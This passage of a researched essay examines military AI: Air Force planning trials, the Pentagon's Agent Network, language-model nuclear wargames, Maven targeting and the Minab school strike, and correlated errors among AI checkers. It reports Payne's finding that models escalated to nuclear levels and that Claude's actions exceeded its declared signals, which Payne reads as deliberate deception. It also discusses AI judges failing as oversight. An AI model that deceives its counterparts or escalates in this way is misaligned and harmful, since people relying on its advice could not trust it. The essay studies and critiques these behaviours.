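Another DASH followed in July, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. In the scenario, the rules of engagement changed during the fight. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no viability score but quotes Ohlund saying that the experiment focused on game theory, as will later ones. This could bring the tests closer to the question that viability leaves open, since game theory deals with how an opponent will respond. The Air Force also wants to move tools that pass these trials to the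 classified networks its crews use in war.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon has begun to deploy similar software. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The network's AI agents are programs that carry out a series of tasks for a user. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists the first uses as military decision-making and predictive targeting. The contractors are Lumbra and Palantir. Every American regional command was already using Palantir's Maven system by March 2026.

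The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision. That would put a human in the loop in the usual sense, but perhaps not under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, because the agents can raise an option that nobody asked for. The agents may produce options in seconds, but checking them will take longer, as it did in Las Vegas.

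The announcement promises rigorous testing but gives no results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word or part of a word, so it will get some complex problems wrong. An agent can partly avoid this limit by handing tasks such as fuel calculations to an ordinary program, but someone has to make sure that it does.

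A Pentagon intelligence-security official who doesn't work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices are now building their own agents. The official said that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge, and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible. In DASH, every program faced the same problems and the Air Force graded the answers. An office that builds its own agent may have no such test results, which would leave its commander little basis for deciding how much to trust a strange recommendation.

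## Language models in simulated crises

AI agents usually run on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. When asked for a plan, it writes some reasoning and then a recommendation, both drawing on the histories, manuals and novels in its training text.

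AlphaGo had some evidence from millions of finished games that move 37 would work, but a language model has no such record for a blockade or a nuclear crisis. Its unusual recommendation may be a good new idea, but it may also come from a theory that strategists have written a lot about, or from the wording of the question. It takes separate evidence to show that the recommendation is better than what experts would suggest, and not just different.

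Researchers mostly study how language models behave in crises by using wargames, in which players make decisions for the sides in an imaginary conflict. Many recent wargames involve nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. A model could still influence the advice those people receive.

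### National security experts and GPT-4

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to human experts and to two long-outdated language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version reports 107 participants in 21 teams, with backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces and government.

In the scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president, who wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order of priority. They first recommend when the ships may fire and how to use a new AI weapon. Whatever they advise, the president lets the weapon fire on its own, and it accidentally causes Chinese casualties. The players then recommend how to respond. The language models simulated whole teams of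 six, including their discussions, in 80 games for each version of the experiment.

The two moves offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of them about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The small number of human teams weakens this evidence of agreement. If 10 of 21 teams choose an action, the true rate among such experts could plausibly be between 28 and 68 percent, so a model could differ a lot from them without the difference being statistically significant.

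Both models tended to hold fire unless fired upon, but they gave the AI weapon more freedom than the experts did. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire by itself, while GPT-4 tended to let it choose targets but leave the firing to a person.

Adding the president's priorities to the briefing also changed the models' choices. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. GPT-4 was less likely to order forces to hold fire, but it did not fire more often. The experiment could not score which response was better.

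Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, which were closer to those of the experts. The written reasoning therefore seems to affect the decision, even if it doesn't give the real reasons for it. But the simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices, though a real team of pacifists would presumably have played differently.

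### Payne's nuclear tournament

Newer models played against one another in a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games, with 329 turns in all. No people played. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, and predicted the opponent's next action.
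2. It declared an intended action, called a signal, and chose an actual one, which could be different.
3. The game revealed both actions at once. The side that had escalated further gained territory, and gained more the wider the gap.

A side won outright if it gained a large enough lead in territory; otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made it one to three steps more extreme.

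The models chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number, which the models did not see. All-out conventional war is 100, a nuclear strike on a military target is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850 and full nuclear war is 1,000. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
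|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. But a threat against cities ranks above an actual strike on Payne's scale, so a side that only made such a threat would seem to count as having used a weapon. The true figure may be somewhat lower. (The study also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which is the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).)

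No model chose any of the eight options for concessions. The models' mildest action was to return to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

GPT-5.2's play changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. Payne attributes this mainly to time pressure but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories. One story included a warning that failing to strike first would mean "certain destruction", which could encourage a nuclear attack even without a deadline.

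### Signals and deception

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Its actions went beyond its signals in 70 percent of cases at the middle levels and 60 percent at the upper levels. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Some of Claude's written reasoning fits this interpretation. After one accident, it wrote that the opponent did not know the escalation was unintended, and that this could "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

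The numbers alone are less convincing, because Payne's appendices conflict on when the opponent sees a signal. According to one passage, the opponent sees it only on the next turn, together with the action. If so, a signal could help build a reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the action it accompanied.

Accidents also make some actions look like deception. In one game GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign, at level 725, and chose that action, but an accident turned it into full nuclear war. Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000. A critic on the forum LessWrong counts 46 accidents in the tournament, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. Since the models took at least 268 nuclear-level actions, accidents probably explain only a minority of the gaps between Claude's signals and its actions.

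The critic mainly objects that accidents could make an action more extreme but never less. Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars, and the table lists both under GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third. Payne reports this, but anyone who sees only the table would conclude that GPT-5.2 chose to destroy cities more often than the other models, although it never chose to do so.

### Why the models escalated

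The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. If one side announced that it was considering nuclear weapons and the other used one, the side that used it gained territory, whether or not its opponent was intimidated. Opponents reduced their escalation after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. A concession lost territory and gained nothing in return, so it isn't surprising that no model made one. The models saw the balance of territory each turn and could have learned this from experience.

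The scenarios pushed the models in the same direction. In one, the models were told that the leader would lose his allies if he backed down. In another, whoever held more territory at the deadline would get all of a disputed mineral deposit. The models didn't always give in to this pressure. When told that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, Claude pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate. It opened by returning to its original positions and later won that game.

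Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that training text is another cause. They argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that no model can learn from. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on a different selection of texts.

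### Newer studies with more answers

Payne's 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about any one model. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, collected far more data, about 380,000 answers, from a simpler task. They asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and asked each model every question five times.

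In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. These rates are much lower than Payne's, but Payne counts games in which either side reaches the nuclear level on any turn, whereas Jensen and colleagues count single decisions. If a model had a 10 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 88 percent of 20-turn games.

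All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. Full agreement can be this low even when a model is fairly consistent. If, on every question, a model gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time, all five answers would agree on 44 percent of questions. But at least four would agree on 84 percent, so the models must be fairly consistent on some questions and very inconsistent on others.

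Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be prejudice or a sensible judgment about a weaker state with few other options, and Jensen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish the two. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

The language a model reasons in and the way a dispute is framed can change its advice, even though neither gives it new information about the enemy's forces. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised the only nuclear power in a dispute after the same nine rounds of escalation each time. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), based on a simulated crisis over Greenland,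 finds that framing the dispute in terms of norms greatly reduced escalation.

### NATO's Frontlines of Rasputitsa

A wargame can also test whether language models help human players. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tried this on 28 November 2025 in an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, after the Russian word for the muddy season. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), it had three phases:

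- AI played a complete game by itself. It told a coherent story but made critical mistakes in procedure.
- People and AI played together, with the AI explaining the rules, interpreting what players wanted to do and helping to judge the results. It taught the game well but was less accurate in carrying it out.
- They tried again after the staff had put the rules into a more structured format. The AI followed the rules much better and gave clearer judgments.

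The third phase resembles the Air Force's planning experiments, in which the best program also relied on carefully prepared data. The centre gives no figures, and it did not measure whether people made better decisions with AI than without it. The results are more useful as a warning about the first phase. A model can write a convincing account of a campaign while breaking the rules of the game, and a reader who doesn't know those rules may not notice.

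Panda and Reddie recommend similar supporting roles, such as writing scenarios, suggesting how an enemy might respond and analysing notes after a game. They object to replacing the players with models, because the main purpose of a wargame is to study how people make decisions.

### Crises without a true score

A simulated crisis has no true outcome to check against. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody knows whether a given threat would have ended a crisis or started a nuclear war. The simulation's designer therefore has to decide how the enemy reacts and how bad each result is.

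Those choices can reverse the answer. Suppose, with invented odds, that a leader can give up a province or make a nuclear threat. The threat has a 50 percent chance of saving the province, a 40 percent chance of failing harmlessly and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. In a game that treats nuclear war as just another way to lose, the threat is better because it wins half the time, while giving up never wins. But if losing the province counts as 1 unit of harm and nuclear war as W units, giving up causes 1 unit and the threat causes an average of 0.4 + 0.1 · W. The threat is then better only if W is less than 6, and hardly any leader would accept that nuclear war is less than six times as bad as losing the province. In Payne's game, a side could even win by launching a full nuclear attack.

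Using human players would not entirely solve this problem, because people also take risks in games that they would avoid in life. Panda and Reddie say that wargames, at least anecdotally, overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Still, having experienced officials play Payne's game under the same rules would show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. If the officials also reached 450 in most games, the models' behaviour would look much less alarming.

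None of these studies shows that a language model found a better strategy than human experts. Lamparth and colleagues do show some differences from experts, but only for old models. Payne's tournament had winners, but the ranking depended on the setup, since Claude won all six games without a deadline and only two of six with one. The strategies were not especially unfamiliar either, since the models wrote about credibility and escalation in much the same terms as the American strategists of the 1960s. Payne did find one apparent departure from human practice. The models treated full nuclear war as the line not to cross, whereas governments since 1945 have avoided any nuclear use, and nothing in the study suggests that the models' approach is an improvement.

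The best-supported finding is that language models' answers in simulated crises depend on the setup, including details that should not matter. An officer can test for this by asking the same question several times, varying the wording and the order of the options. If the recommendation keeps changing, she has little reason to prefer it to her own plan. A recommendation that stays the same is probably not caused by the wording, but the model may still be repeating a mistake from its training text.

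## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

Targeting software can also repeat mistakes, because it relies on military databases that may be out of date. The United States used such software heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 together with Israeli attacks. The campaign matters because people had to review the large number of targets that a war involves, and because two American missiles destroyed an elementary school on the first day. No public evidence suggests that the software produced a brilliant or unfamiliar strategy.

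### What Maven does

The software is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description. Together with press reports, it suggests roughly these steps:

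1. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had connected it to 179 sources by 2024.
2. Image-recognition programs search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. People can confirm or correct the labels.
3. Maven compares such findings with existing records, including military databases, and suggests targets. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that it suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.
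4. It proposes and ranks weapons for each strike, taking account of distance, fuel and the time needed to reach the target.
5. A person picks the target and the weapon and orders the strike. In a planned campaign, intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders review the target first.
6. New images appear on the same map, and staff use them to judge the damage.

Maven also includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which analysts can question in ordinary English. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that does not itself recommend targets, and notes that much of Maven is older than any such model.

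### Tempo and staffing

Bloomberg, the Washington Post and CSIS all report that American forces struck 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. People probably had longer than that to approve each one, because planners had drawn up targets for the first day before the war began. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a total of more than 13,000 on 10 November, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). Neither figure shows how many targets Maven suggested. If the Post's figure of "hundreds" is right for the first day, many of that day's targets must have come from elsewhere.

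CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not show the calculation. Its most concrete comparison comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person using Maven handled about 100 times as many as each person on the 2003 team.

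Most of that gain could come from faster data collection. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If the older team spent 100 hours of staff time on a target, three of them on analysis, the newer team would have one hour in total. Even if Maven gathered all the data instantly, people would have a third as much time to analyse each target as before. These are rough figures about different groups, and Maven does some of the analysis itself, so the results need not be worse. CSIS gives evidence about speed and staffing, but it would need a count of wrong targets to support its claim that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour.

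### The school in Minab

The two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The death tolls differ:

- Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story.
- Reuters gave 168, a figure quoted by Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*.
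- Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave at least 156 in November, according to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. His list includes at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents who were trying to get their children out.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not published its report. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from a Bloomberg story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In it, officials speaking anonymously describe a series of preventable failures.

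The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

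The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. The dates do not quite fit, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been older, or staff may not have recognised the building as a school.

The officials also blame haste. In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to settle the targets. With Maven, work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials don't know whether one would have exposed the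 mistake.

UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. They found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the investigators report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

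The final report may settle some of this. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it back until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, still reported no official explanation for the strike.

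### What is known about Maven's part

There is no official finding that AI chose the school. According to Gupta, a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven had nominated it, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Officials cited by Bloomberg say the site went into Maven with other potential targets and emerged as a recommended target for the first day. This suggests the mistake was in the record before Maven processed it, but does not show whether the software ranked the site highly or people put it on the first day's list themselves.

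The officials do say that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Both accounts can be true, since the software may have worked as designed while its users believed it did more.

Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the Armed Services Committee, said in November that there was "no reason to believe" AI had been involved in targeting at all in the war, but that she wanted to know for certain (ABNA24, *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*). Her statement is hard to reconcile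 with the officials' account, though she may be right about the school.

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three other senators asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter also mentions a military interdiction that commanders called off after AI-generated falsehoods allegedly got into an intelligence report. Somebody may have caught that error in time, but the senators gave no details, so the case is weak evidence that human review works.

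### Whether approval amounts to control

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. In April he added that people were always in the loop. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Nothing public contradicts this, even for the strike on the school, which people also approved.

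People disagree about how much human approval achieves. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan congressional body, held a hearing in Washington titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other research and policy organisations and a university ethics centre. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing did not test the military's answer.

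Speed can also protect people. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and more Americans might have died in a slower attack. Staff who no longer have to copy data between eight or nine separate systems could also spend that time on checking. People also made targeting mistakes before Maven. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

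Defense One takes the opposite view, that Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could validate them. The Minab record only partly supports this, because it had been wrong for about nine years and a slower process had not corrected it. But haste removed some of the last chances to notice the error, and a staff that has to approve 1,000 targets cannot examine each one as carefully as it could if there were 100.

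Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armies cannot keep their present standard of oversight at this speed and must redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments people must make, and to use AI to improve checking as well as targeting. He also notes that a lawful strike may still be unwise. In British practice, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead.

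Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove this restriction, along with another on domestic surveillance, and permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused, arguing that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it is challenging in court. The weapons restriction would not have prevented the Minab strike, whatever Claude's part in it, because Maven leaves the decision to strike to a person.

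### Why an outdated record passes review

A reviewer who checks a target usually sees the same record as the software, so reviewers can do their jobs properly and still approve a strike based on a false record. If the record describes a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the coordinates will match the building, the weapon will suit it, and a lawyer who believes the description will conclude that the building is a military target.

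Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are out of date (the numbers are invented). An outdated record can be consistent, so an analyst, a weapons specialist and a lawyer may each miss all ten, much as several Go programs with the same flaw missed the ring.

Misplaced trust in the software makes this worse. An officer who thinks that Maven flags nine out of ten outdated records will estimate that about one in 1,000 of the unflagged records is out of date. If Maven does not check for outdated records at all, the true figure is still one in 100. This is a form of automation bias, and even a diligent officer can fall into it if she is wrong about what the software does.

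A useful check uses information from outside the record. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a site with a new satellite image, 20 analysts can check all 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. They could start with the sites with the oldest images. If they recognise eight of the ten mistakes, two remain. The civilian-harm teams did related work when they mapped who lived and worked around a target. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and the function has already caught some anomalies. It can catch an outdated record only if it has newer information to compare with the record, such as a recent image or the analyst's note from 2019.

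Some reviewers may have had such information. Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated material. If so, better data alone would not have saved the school, because someone also had to act on it.

The school in Minab looked like an ordinary target on a list of naval facilities, so an officer who questions only strange recommendations would have approved it. This mistake was the opposite of AlphaGo's move 37, which looked wrong to experts but was good. Anyone with a recent photograph of the school could have caught the mistake without knowing how Maven ranks its targets.

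A plan whose logic nobody can follow is harder to check. Suppose a program recommends bombing an empty road and leaving the enemy's headquarters alone for a week. An officer can confirm from a photograph that the road is empty. But even with perfect data and plenty of time, she might not know whether to approve the plan, because she can't tell whether the recommendation is a mistake or correctly anticipates that the enemy will need that road on the sixth day.

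## Ways to check a plan that nobody understands

An officer can check a route by tracing it on a map. If it uses 20 roads, she looks up those 20 roads and knows whether it reaches the port. A plan like the one to bomb an empty road is much harder to check, because it has to work whatever the enemy does. If the enemy has ten options at each of five points in the campaign, the fighting could unfold in 100,000 ways. To be sure of the plan, she would need a good response to every one of them.

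To say that a plan wins means that, after its first move, the side using it has an answer to every enemy reply, then to every reply to that answer, and so on until it wins. In the early 1980s, mathematicians proved that for chess and Go on boards of any size, the time needed to find out who wins with perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. (The proof for Go assumes one common version of the rule against repeating a position.) If each extra row doubled the work, for example, ten extra rows would multiply it by about 1,000. The proofs cover every possible method, so no program can avoid this growth on all positions.

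Many hard puzzles have solutions that are easy to check. Finding a short tour of 50 cities may take a very long time, but anyone can add up the distances in a proposed tour. Nobody knows a similarly short proof of who wins from a given position in chess or Go on a large board, and most computer scientists doubt that one always exists. This difficulty concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so a particular battle plan may be much easier to check. It may also be harder, because nobody has a complete list of a real enemy's options.

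Refuting a plan is easier than confirming it, because a single reply that defeats the plan is enough. An officer can often understand that reply even if she doesn't understand the plan.

### The odds that a rejected plan is good

Suppose that a planning system errs in 5 percent of its plans, and that another 2 percent are excellent but look wrong. Experts flag 90 percent of the errors and all of the excellent plans. With these invented figures, 1,000 plans divide as follows:

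| | Plans | Flagged by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 45 |
| Excellent plans that look wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary sound plans | 930 | 0 |

The experts flag 65 plans, of which 20 are excellent. So about 31 percent of the flagged plans are good, compared with 95 percent of all the plans.

Whether to accept a flagged plan depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that it is good, G how much better a good one does than the staff's own plan, and L how much worse a bad one does. Accepting pays on average if

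p · G > (1 − p) · L

or, rearranged, if G/L is greater than (1 − p)/p. Here that is 45/20, so the gain has to be more than 2.25 times the loss. Suppose that an excellent plan saves 300 lives compared with the staff's plan and an error costs 100. Accepting all 65 flagged plans then saves 20 · 300 − 45 · 100 = 1,500 lives. If the gain is 100 lives and the loss 300, accepting them costs 11,500.

A commander rarely knows G or L well, so she would want better odds before deciding. A further check improves the odds if good plans pass it more often than bad ones. If 90 percent of the 20 excellent plans pass and only 20 percent of the 45 errors do, 18 excellent plans and 9 errors remain. A plan that passes is then good two times out of three, and accepting it is worthwhile if the gain is more than half the loss. If good and bad plans pass equally often, the odds stay at 20 to 45, however much work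 went into the check.

### Agreement between AIs

Hill and Blair want to replace understanding with cross-checking, in which several independently developed AIs analyse the same problem. The commander can act without an explanation if their answers match, and people investigate if they differ. The idea comes from field artillery, where crews fire only when separately calculated aiming data match within a set tolerance. Hill and Blair argue that people who have to supervise everything will either approve plans without thought or slow the system to human speed.

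Aiming data have one right answer, so two crews can check their work by comparing numbers. Comparing campaign plans requires someone to define what counts as agreement, because two good plans may send the same brigade to different places.

The benefit also depends heavily on whether the AIs make the same mistakes. If two checkers each err with probability e, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both err on the same plan is

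e<sup>2</sup> + r · e · (1 − e)

With an error rate of 5 percent, this gives:

| Correlation between their errors | Both err |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

When the correlation between two checkers' errors is 0.5, both are wrong about ten times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. The second checker still catches almost half of the first one's mistakes.

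Requiring systems to agree also loses good plans. Suppose three systems each have a 30 percent chance of finding a rare good plan, independently of one another. At least one finds it 66 percent of the time, but all three find it only 2.7 percent of the time. When only one or two find it, the systems disagree, and the decision goes to people who think the plan looks wrong.

The two problems combine when a second AI independently proposes one of the 65 flagged plans. It seems natural to take this as good news. The table assumes that the second AI also errs 5 percent of the time and finds good plans 30 percent of the time, and that when both AIs err, they propose the same bad plan:

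| How the two AIs are related | Excellent plans both propose | Errors both propose | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 6 | 2.25 | 73% |
| Errors correlate at 0.5 | 6 | 23.6 | 20% |
| Errors and discoveries both correlate at 0.5 | 13 | 23.6 | 35% |

The plan had a 31 percent chance of being good before the second AI agreed. In the second row, the second AI's agreement lowers that chance, because the AIs make the same mistake more often than the same discovery.

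Asking the other AIs to evaluate the plan may help, since recognising a good move is usually easier than finding one. But the Go programs with the ring weakness misjudged the position even when it was already on the board.

### How often models share mistakes

Language models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with another measure. It also found that AI judges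 give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what a panel of such models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that carry as much information as k correlated ones is

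k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39), about 2.2. Adding more models of this kind cannot raise the figure above 1/r, about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality.

Some of this clustering may come from difficult questions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this point about questions that all 32 of its models got wrong. Kohli tried to account for difficulty by grouping questions by how much human judges disagreed about them. On his main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall, but human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a machine.

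Using a variety of AI judges helps less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the style of instructions did not remove the shared errors. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) includes newer models and tests whether judges can find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges mostly agreed with each other but much less with the older GPT-5.5 and o3. The paper treats the four as two groups, one that tends to place the error early and one that tends to place it late.

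None of these tasks involved planning a battle. Predicting real outcomes is closer to that, and *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) studies such predictions for commercial experiments that compare two versions of a product. Two differently configured judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the actual results.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about world events, but this is poor evidence that the models forecast in similar ways. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If half of the events happened, the errors of two programs that picked random forecasts between 30 and 70 percent would have a correlation of about 0.95.

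A majority vote among models can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14 percent of the questions.

Checkers that tend to make the same mistakes can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program and many of their programs failed on the same inputs. This time AI agents wrote the programs, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran 48 of them on a million test cases, and two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with about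 115 if their failures had been unrelated. Yet on average a single program failed 387 times, and a majority vote of three failed only 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. If a commander gives three planning systems the same vague order, all three could fail for the same reason, and a clearer order might then help more than a fourth system.

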